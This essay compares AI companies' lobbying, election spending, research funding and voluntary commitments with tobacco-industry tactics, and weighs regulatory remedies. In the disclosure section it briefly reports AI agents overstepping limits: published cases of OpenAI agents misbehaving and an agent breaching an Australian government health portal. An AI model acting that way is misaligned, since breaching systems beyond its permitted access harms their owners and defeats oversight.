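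These totals don't show what the companies wanted. POGO notes that some of them favour more oversight than others, and a company may lobby for a government contract as well as against a safety law. Companies have also had many bills to lobby for or against. Members of the current Congress have introduced at least 99 related to AI, about half of them aimed at reducing harm.

### Election spending

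AI money has also gone into super PACs, US campaign groups that may spend unlimited amounts on an election as long as they don't coordinate with the candidates. The first big one, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 and wants a single federal law to override state laws on AI. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) lists its main donors as the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Anna Brockman, who gave $25 million.

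A rival network, Public First, supports tighter regulation. Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave it $1 million. In February 2026, Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, a related nonprofit, saying it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" (WYSU, 2026). Sledge reports that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from using the money on elections. This restriction may matter less than it seems to, because a gift that pays for a group's other work frees other donors' money for campaigns. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reports that Public First Action gave nearly $10 million to an affiliated super PAC during one reporting period. Meta and Google have also put money into state races, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026).

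The two networks spent $50.7 million on the congressional primaries. They spent $21.3 million of this supporting or opposing one candidate, Alex Bores, who was running for the Democratic nomination in New York's 12th district. Public First's side supported Bores as a champion of AI regulation, Leading the Future opposed him, and he lost. An industry lobbyist told Fortune (2026) that it was the only race up to then in which the two sides had fought each other directly. The networks became more cautious after that. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election.

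By November 6, AI-focused super PACs had spent $72.3 million, according to Gage's provisional figures. Groups on the industry's side spent $27.9 million, while safety groups and populist opponents of the AI companies spent $44.4 million. These figures contradict, for election spending, an AI safety campaigner's statement to POGO in October that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". The statement had looked more plausible in July, when Axios found safety groups far behind the industry in fundraising. Some of the money on the safety side also comes from people who run an AI company, which makes it harder to describe the industry as a single bloc opposed to regulation.

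An article on the website of the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu reports that 25 of the 28 candidates backed by Leading the Future had won their primaries, with two still to face a vote, and that every candidate backed by Public First Action except Bores had won. But a group can raise its success rate by supporting people who are going to win anyway. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows that this happened with Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, whose candidates won all 74 races in which they were favourites but only ten of the 18 competitive races.

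The industry did badly in the November general election. Most Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost, including the South Carolina candidate who was the groups' biggest bet (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) also found that the pro-AI groups struggled to turn money into victories. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reported an early count in which the two industries' super PACs lost nine of 12 competitive races, though most of that money came from cryptocurrency companies. By contrast, all 11 candidates whom the populist groups opposed were defeated, according to Gage. Voters also went against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres.

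The super PACs were not responsible for all of these results. Democrats won by wide margins across the country, and Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, judges that AI did not decide people's votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Many of the Republicans the industry backed would probably have lost with or without its help, and some of the populists' targets may also have lost because of the national swing to the Democrats. The spending may still have achieved something despite the losses. White argues that much of the cryptocurrency groups' power in Congress comes from lawmakers' fear of them. A group can frighten lawmakers without winning every race, although these results give them less reason to be afraid.

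### Funding research

The best-known comparison between technology and tobacco companies, *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021), concerns universities. It starts in 1954, when cigarette makers published an advertisement in more than 400 newspapers promising to cooperate with public-health researchers. The companies then set up a research council which, by 1986, had spent over $130 million and supported nearly 2,600 scientific papers. Most of the money went to work unrelated to the health effects of smoking. Lawyers often chose the projects, and they rejected proposals that treated smoking as dangerous. The companies could point to the council in court as proof of their social responsibility.

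Abdalla and Abdalla examined the published CVs of 267 computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto for financial ties to 14 technology companies, including Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. Among professors whose funding they could establish, 52% had received a grant or award from one of the companies. Including former employment, internships and funding for graduate study raised the share to 84%. Among those who had written at least one paper on the ethics of AI, the figures were 58% and 97%.

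The 97% figure covers only 33 people, and a single internship years ago was enough to be counted. Abdalla and Abdalla could not establish whether 118 of the 267 professors had received direct funding, so the true share could be anywhere from 29% to 73%. Their tables also show that 48 of the 83 AI professors with known funding (58%) had taken company grants, the same share as in the ethics group. There is therefore no sign in the direct grants that companies were singling out potential critics. Companies seem to have funded AI researchers generally, including those who write about ethics.

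Abdalla and Abdalla argue that money can distort research without anyone intending it, since professors who need grants will tend to choose questions that funders like. They do not claim that technology companies meant to do this. The tobacco industry's intentions became known only through its internal documents, and when they wrote, no lawsuit had forced technology companies to release internal documents about their dealings with academics.

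Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, explain how company funding can change which methods a field uses, even if every researcher is honest and none changes their opinions. Suppose half the scientists in a field use methods that tend to find harm and half use methods that tend not to. A company funds only the second half, without interfering in their work. The funded scientists publish more, get better jobs and train more students, and after some years most of the field uses their methods. Bak-Coleman and colleagues call this *industrial selection*, and they cite heart research, where drug companies funded and promoted scientists whose methods tended to make certain drugs look safe.

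Companies can also apply different standards of proof to favorable and unfavorable findings. In one study of well-being, Meta's researchers accepted a benefit as real if there was less than a 10% probability of seeing a result that large by chance. A later collaboration between Meta and academics tested whether leaving the platform affected voting in the 2020 US election. It found a 2.6% fall in votes for Donald Trump, with a 1.5% probability of seeing a change that large by chance. Because the team had tested many outcomes, they followed normal practice and adjusted the probability to 7.6%, then called the result not significant. The adjusted figure would still have met the threshold used in the well-being study.

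Disclosure is also patchy. Meta's research blog lists more than a thousand people the company has funded, while Bak-Coleman and colleagues found only 472 papers by independent academics that acknowledge its support. These numbers don't give a rate of concealment, because one counts people and the other counts papers, and some of the people may have published nothing relevant. Bak-Coleman and colleagues also found some academics who had failed to declare company funding.

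Nearly all of these examples involve social media, particularly Meta. The few about AI include Google's dismissal of the researcher Timnit Gebru, who, in their account, had refused to retract work on the problems of large language models. For chatbots, then, the evidence shows that companies have the means and a reason to influence research, but there are few documented cases of them doing so. There are also some counterexamples, such as the conference that published Birhane and colleagues' attack on the AI industry even though it had taken money from technology companies in each of the years that Abdalla and Abdalla checked.

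### Reputation and the White House Accord

Companies manage their reputations partly through publicity. Birhane and colleagues mention a multimillion-dollar campaign in which Meta presented data centres as a blessing for farming towns in Iowa and New Mexico. They also cite an analysis of the *New York Times*'s coverage of AI, in which 67% of quotations came from people at commercial technology companies and 6% from civil society.

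A company can also improve its reputation by making promises. On September 29, 2026, companies made voluntary commitments by signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump, whose administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI in general. According to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026), the White House said on December 3 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later, so the companies will choose their auditors before those standards exist.

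Public-health researchers have reason to distrust voluntary agreements, because industries use them to resist regulation, as drinks companies did when they fought South Africa's sugar tax. Some AI companies have already shown less support for binding rules than their earlier statements suggested. According to the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, OpenAI's Sam Altman called regulation "essential" before Congress and was lobbying against a minor safety provision 15 months later.

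Still, unlike many voluntary codes, the Accord has deadlines and calls for outside auditors, and a government that couldn't get a law through Congress quickly might sensibly begin with promises. Whether the Accord replaces regulation or leads to it will depend partly on the Congress that takes office in January 2027. If the companies cite it as a reason to vote down a binding law, they will be using it much as the drinks companies used theirs, but the comparison will fail if they instead support a law that makes its commitments compulsory.

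## Whether the tobacco comparison holds

People who compare AI companies with tobacco companies often leave part of the argument unstated. Written out, it goes like this:

1. AI companies use the tactics in the industry playbook.
2. Tobacco companies used those tactics to protect a product that they knew was harmful.
3. So governments should treat AI companies as they treat tobacco companies.

The first premise is largely true, since AI companies lobby, fund researchers and make voluntary promises. The second is also true, but the conclusion follows only if companies that use these tactics are usually hiding something similar. Some critics think AI companies are. Guest (2026) writes in *We've been here before!* that there is much to suggest they are "knowingly misleading us". Guest's evidence is mainly that technology companies fund academics, often with little acknowledgement. How much this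 proves depends on how many companies with nothing to hide do the same.

### What shared tactics prove

Suppose there are 200 industries, half of them harmful and half harmless. Of the harmful industries, 90 lobby against regulation. So do 80 of the harmless ones, because regulation costs money whatever a company sells. Of the 170 industries that lobby, 90 are harmful, so learning that an industry lobbies raises the probability that it is harmful from 50% to only about 53%.

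Now suppose that 60 of the harmful industries conceal internal evidence of harm, and only five of the harmless ones do (perhaps they hid an alarming early result that later turned out to be wrong). Of the 65 industries that conceal such evidence, 60 are harmful, so the probability that an industry caught doing so is harmful rises to 92%.

The ratio between the two groups matters most, and in this example it is 90 to 80 for lobbying and 60 to 5 for concealment. Nobody knows the real figures. Snowdon's complaint about the missing control group is effectively that researchers have never collected the second number in each pair.

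Finding more tactics raises the suspicion less than one might expect, because the tactics go together. A company that employs lobbyists will probably also join trade associations, make donations and answer consultations, so finding a tenth tactic adds little to finding the first. Ten tactics, each as common as lobbying is in the example, would raise the suspicion to 76% if each were independent evidence, but because they are not, the actual figure would be lower.

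Tobacco companies hid what they knew for decades, so a lack of known concealment by AI companies is only weak evidence that there is none. If outsiders discover one in ten concealments during an industry's early years, finding none should lower a 50% suspicion of concealment to about 47%.

### Knowledge and concealment

Health researchers used tobacco companies' internal documents to prove that executives had known for decades that smoking caused cancer and that nicotine was addictive, and had hidden it. *Corporate Vectors of Chronic Disease* (Chartres, Apollonio and colleagues, 2026) describes an archive at the University of California, San Francisco, with more than 24 million documents from the tobacco, drug, opioid, fossil fuel, food and chemical industries. Lawsuits, whistleblowers and information requests made such documents public. According to *Why addressing conflicts of interest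 is essential to progress* (Gilmore, Barry and Fabbri, 2025), tobacco companies also engineered cigarettes to be as addictive as possible and put lawyers in charge of some research so that they could hide the findings.

The archive contains similar cases from other industries. In 1980 the chemical companies DuPont and 3M learned that two of eight DuPont employees who had been pregnant while working there had babies with eye or facial defects. Eight pregnancies are too few to prove that a chemical was responsible, but DuPont's statement to its employees that there was no known evidence of harm at their exposure levels is damning whatever later studies found. The archive covers only industries that its researchers already consider harmful, so it can't supply the missing figure for harmless ones.

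Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) use the tobacco example more carefully in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. California's governor had asked for advice on regulating the most capable AI models, and they looked at how earlier industries behaved when governments were first deciding what to do. Strong evidence that smoking caused lung cancer appeared in the 1950s. In 1954 the manufacturers paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty, while research they privately funded confirmed the danger. The first US regulation, in 1966, required one line on each packet saying that smoking "may be hazardous". The companies had lobbied for that line instead of a stronger warning, and fought a proposal in South Dakota to print a skull and crossbones. Weaker federal rules then overrode the states' efforts.

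Bommasani and colleagues say they don't assume AI companies have the same motives as tobacco companies. Their argument depends only on AI developers knowing more about their models' risks than anyone else does. A company in that position can mislead the public if it wants to, so they recommend that governments require disclosure and have independent experts check it. The objection about shared tactics doesn't apply to this version of the comparison, because it doesn't infer guilt from those tactics.

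AI companies have disclosed a lot about their models. By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) misbehaving, according to Fortune. Tobacco companies published nothing comparable about cigarettes in the 1950s. But these disclosures are selective. Anthropic's risk reports run to hundreds of pages, but its chief executive says "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

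Some disclosures also came late or not at all. An OpenAI agent breached an Australian government health portal in June 2026, and Information Age (November 2026) reports that the government didn't hear of it until September. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, OpenAI has not said whether it reported the breach to the EU's AI Office, and it did not report a May incident involving RubyGems, a public library of software. LawAI adds that the law is unclear about which incidents companies must report, which may partly explain OpenAI's silence. The three-month delay deserves criticism, but it is far less serious than tobacco companies hiding for decades that smoking causes cancer.

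Staff have also spoken out. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, *AISN #81*. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, left soon afterwards and called its culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports (October 2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, cite reporting that many employees of both companies think their most powerful internal models can no longer be released safely. These people know things that outsiders don't, so their opinions are evidence, but a judgment about risk is weaker evidence than a memo recording a result that the company then denied.

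AI companies have been candid mostly about harms other than those public-health researchers study. Amodei's September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* names loss of control over AI systems, cyberattacks, bioterrorism and economic disruption. A company can be frank about all of these and still say little about whether its chatbot makes depressed users worse. The equivalent of the tobacco papers would be an internal study of that question that the company kept from the public. The closest example so far is probably Meta's internal research on Instagram and body image, but it concerns social media.

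### Companies that ask for regulation

Tobacco companies spent decades denying that their product was dangerous, whereas the heads of several AI companies say that theirs could be catastrophic. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law for the most capable models that would include risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators working inside the companies, a speed limit on using AI to build better AI, and a slower pace of development overall. Amodei opposes a complete pause. VandeHei and Allen report that the plan would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and that Amodei also suggested letting the government block training or releases. On the same day, OpenAI's leaders called for shared limits.

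David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". His argument is about fixed costs. If complying with a law costs $20 million a year (an invented figure), that is 0.1% of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion, but 40% for a start-up that takes in $50 million. The large company might welcome such a law because it burdens the start-up far more.

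A threshold can avoid much of this problem by applying the law only to developers whose spending or computing power exceeds a set amount. But smaller models can be dangerous too, as VandeHei and Allen point out, particularly if anyone can download them and remove their safeguards. Sacks said in September that safety was the developers' responsibility, according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. The approach he prefers has a poor history in public health. British governments took a similar view of cigarettes, and under a voluntary agreement in 1972, packets could carry "health hints" such as advice to leave a long stub. Tobacco companies promoted such agreements to keep binding rules away, and Gilmore, Barry and Fabbri cite a 1989 planning document which shows that the companies knew the agreements didn't work.

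However, companies have also asked for binding rules for selfish reasons. In 2009 Philip Morris, the largest American cigarette maker, backed the law that gave the Food and Drug Administration power to regulate tobacco. Its main rivals opposed the law, and critics called it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act", because limits on advertising make it harder for other brands to take customers from the market leader. Yet anti-smoking groups supported it too, and a law that a company wants for selfish reasons isn't necessarily bad.

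Meta is a less clear example. It resisted regulation for years, but in 2020 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, asked governments for more. In January 2025 the company ended its third-party fact-checking programme in the United States. The programme was voluntary, so ending it didn't contradict the request for regulation, and Zuckerberg may have meant what he said in 2020. But the decision suggests that outsiders shouldn't rely on a company's current views when the political climate may change.

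Several kinds of evidence would help to separate sincere support from strategic support:

- **Cost to the company itself.** Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks, which presumably cost it something. A speed limit for everyone is harder to interpret, because it also protects whoever is ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed slowing it down.
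- **What the company asks for in private.** A speech commits it to very little, and a draft bill says exactly what it wants.
- **Whether it accepts stronger rules from somebody else**, including from state governments.
- **Whether its support lasts** when a bill is close to passing, or when the company has fallen behind its competitors.

Anthropic has already done badly on the second test. In October 2026 Politico obtained a draft bill that the company had been showing lawmakers. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would have let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control,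 so harm to users' mental health would not have counted. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than a rival bill already before Congress and thought it might make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is now.

In the 1960s the tobacco companies got a modest federal law that displaced state regulation, which makes Anthropic's draft bill the closest parallel in the comparison. Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, gave a more innocent explanation. In a reply quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he said that congressional offices had wanted to see the company's existing proposals as legal text, and that the draft left out some things Anthropic would like to see in law. Amodei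 wrote in June that Anthropic had also supported state transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company promised to revise the draft after the criticism. Amodei's November plan is also tougher than the draft. The revised bill will be better evidence of what the company wants than either of Amodei's essays on pacing.

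Lawmakers often don't need to decide whether a company is sincere. They can read a proposal to see whom it binds, who checks compliance, and which existing laws it would remove. Karpf argues that Amodei shouldn't set the industry's pace even if his concern is genuine, and the same applies to any other chief executive.

### Which remedies transfer

Article 5.3 of the WHO's tobacco treaty requires governments to protect health policy from the tobacco industry. Its guidelines are based on a "fundamental and irreconcilable conflict" between the industry's interests and public health. As Gilmore, Barry and Fabbri explain, under the guidelines officials should meet tobacco companies only when strictly necessary, and openly. Governments should also refuse partnerships and non-binding agreements with the industry and give it no preferential treatment. If a similar rule covered AI companies, the White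 House could not have signed its Accord with them.

Gilmore, Barry and Fabbri want to extend this approach to other industries. They think the conflict comes from companies' duty to maximise profit, and that the product determines only how much damage results. This is partly right, but the same argument would apply to a company that makes vaccines. A cigarette maker can't sell a safe cigarette, so nearly every improvement in public health reduces its sales, but an AI company can often make its chatbot safer and keep its customers. Its interests conflict with the public's on particular questions, such as whether to add a safeguard that shortens conversations, so "irreconcilable" seems too strong.

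Epidemiologists could connect smoking with lung cancer by comparing death rates, without the tobacco companies' help. But a regulator who wants to know what an unreleased AI model can do, or how suicidal users respond to a chatbot, needs the model or the company's records. Shutting AI companies out completely would leave the regulator without this information.

Regulators can get the information without giving companies a vote. Chartres and colleagues recommend the International Agency for Research on Cancer's system, in which specialists with a financial conflict of interest share their knowledge in discussions but take no part in the evaluation or its conclusions. An AI regulator could question a company's engineers and require access to its models, while keeping the company off the panel that decides what counts as safe. This is compatible with Article 5.3, under which governments may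 have necessary contact with the industry and should require accurate information from it.

It is uncertain how well Article 5.3 itself works. Tobacco companies now operate through front groups and approach ministries that know little about the rule. *Is It Possible to Solve the Conflicts Over Conflict of Interest?* notes that there was little evidence about which parts of the guidelines had succeeded and why, thirteen years after governments approved them. Chartres and colleagues credit tobacco control with saving more than 37 million lives, but that total also reflects taxes, smoke-free laws and other measures.

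Separating research from company money should transfer fairly well to AI. Chartres and colleagues point to Italy, where the medicines agency taxes drug companies and uses the money to fund independent research. A levy on AI companies could pay for studies of chatbots and for safety evaluators. Under Anthropic's draft bill, companies could have paid their own evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the results, but an evaluator who hopes to be hired again still has a reason to be lenient. Researchers also need usage data and models that only the companies have, and the law would have to provide for that access separately. Chartres and colleagues would also make companies register their studies in advance, so that they couldn't quietly drop an unwelcome result. Registration would work better for trials of how a chatbot affects its users than for the informal tests that engineers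 run every day.

Companies' political conduct is easier to monitor because this requires records of payments and meetings but little technical knowledge. Researchers at the University of Bath already do this for tobacco companies on a public website, TobaccoTactics.

The lawsuits that exposed the tobacco companies' files led to the 1998 Master Settlement Agreement, in which the four largest US manufacturers agreed to payments that Bommasani and colleagues put at $200 billion to $240 billion over the first 25 years. But the settlement came more than 40 years after the early studies. Lawsuits against AI companies could make internal documents public sooner, unless the parties settle first, as Garcia and Character.AI did.

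The threat of litigation can also discourage companies from creating such documents. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes published legal advice that warns businesses about employees who describe a product's dangers in an email. A company that expects to be sued may decide not to study the harm. Casper and colleagues therefore want the law to require developers to assess risks and keep the results, so that developers are no longer safer if they don't know the risks.

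### Whether to wait for evidence

Casper and colleagues mainly criticize the demand that governments wait for better evidence before regulating AI. They print three unlabelled quotations: a doctor's testimony on tobacco from 1965, a paper opposing action on climate change from 1990, and a letter that members of Congress wrote about an AI bill in 2024. It is hard to tell which is which. The exercise is effective but has the same weakness as the argument from lobbying, because people who honestly doubt the evidence also ask for more of it. By 1965 the US Surgeon General had already linked smoking to lung cancer, whereas much of the equivalent research on chatbots hasn't been done yet.

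They also object that a 2024 article calling for evidence-based AI policy didn't disclose the company affiliations of five of its seventeen authors. That was a serious omission. Still, the article's first author, Rishi Bommasani, and one of the five, Fei-Fei Li, later helped lead the California report, which recommends independent evaluations, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting incidents. Casper and colleagues ask for all three, so the two sides agree on more than the dispute suggests.

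The case for waiting is respectable. Early rules may turn out to be useless or even harmful, and governments find bad rules hard to repeal. For example, if regulators had reacted to the surveys linking chatbots with depression by restricting access, they might have taken help away from people who had no therapist. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argues that governments should depart from existing rules only once they know what risks AI adds to those of ordinary computer systems. He has a financial interest in the answer, but his argument doesn't depend on it.

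However, some harms are hard to undo, and a government that waits for proof may be too late to prevent them. Casper and colleagues try to resolve this dilemma by distinguishing two kinds of regulation. *Substantive* regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, like a ban on a food ingredient. *Process* regulation governs how they go about it, like a requirement to print nutritional information. They accept that poor evidence can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but argue that it is a reason to adopt a process rule, because the rule produces the missing evidence.

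They list 15 such rules, including registration of the most capable models, risk assessments by the developer and by outsiders, and public access to edited versions of the documents. They answer the complaint that this is too much work by arguing that the leading companies have already promised to do a lot of it. Against the objection that the information might lead to stricter laws, they argue that a democracy is entitled to act on what it learns. Both replies are convincing for large developers, but the fixed costs that worry Sacks are real for small ones, and a threshold would still be necessary.

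The rules will help public health only if they require developers to collect information about it. Two of the 15 could do so, one requiring developers to monitor how people use a system after its release and the other requiring them to report serious incidents. Regulators would have to count a user's suicide or psychotic episode, and not only a cyberattack, as a possible incident, and let independent researchers see the reports. The tobacco comparison would be much stronger for a company that called for more evidence while opposing those two rules than for one that merely lobbied.
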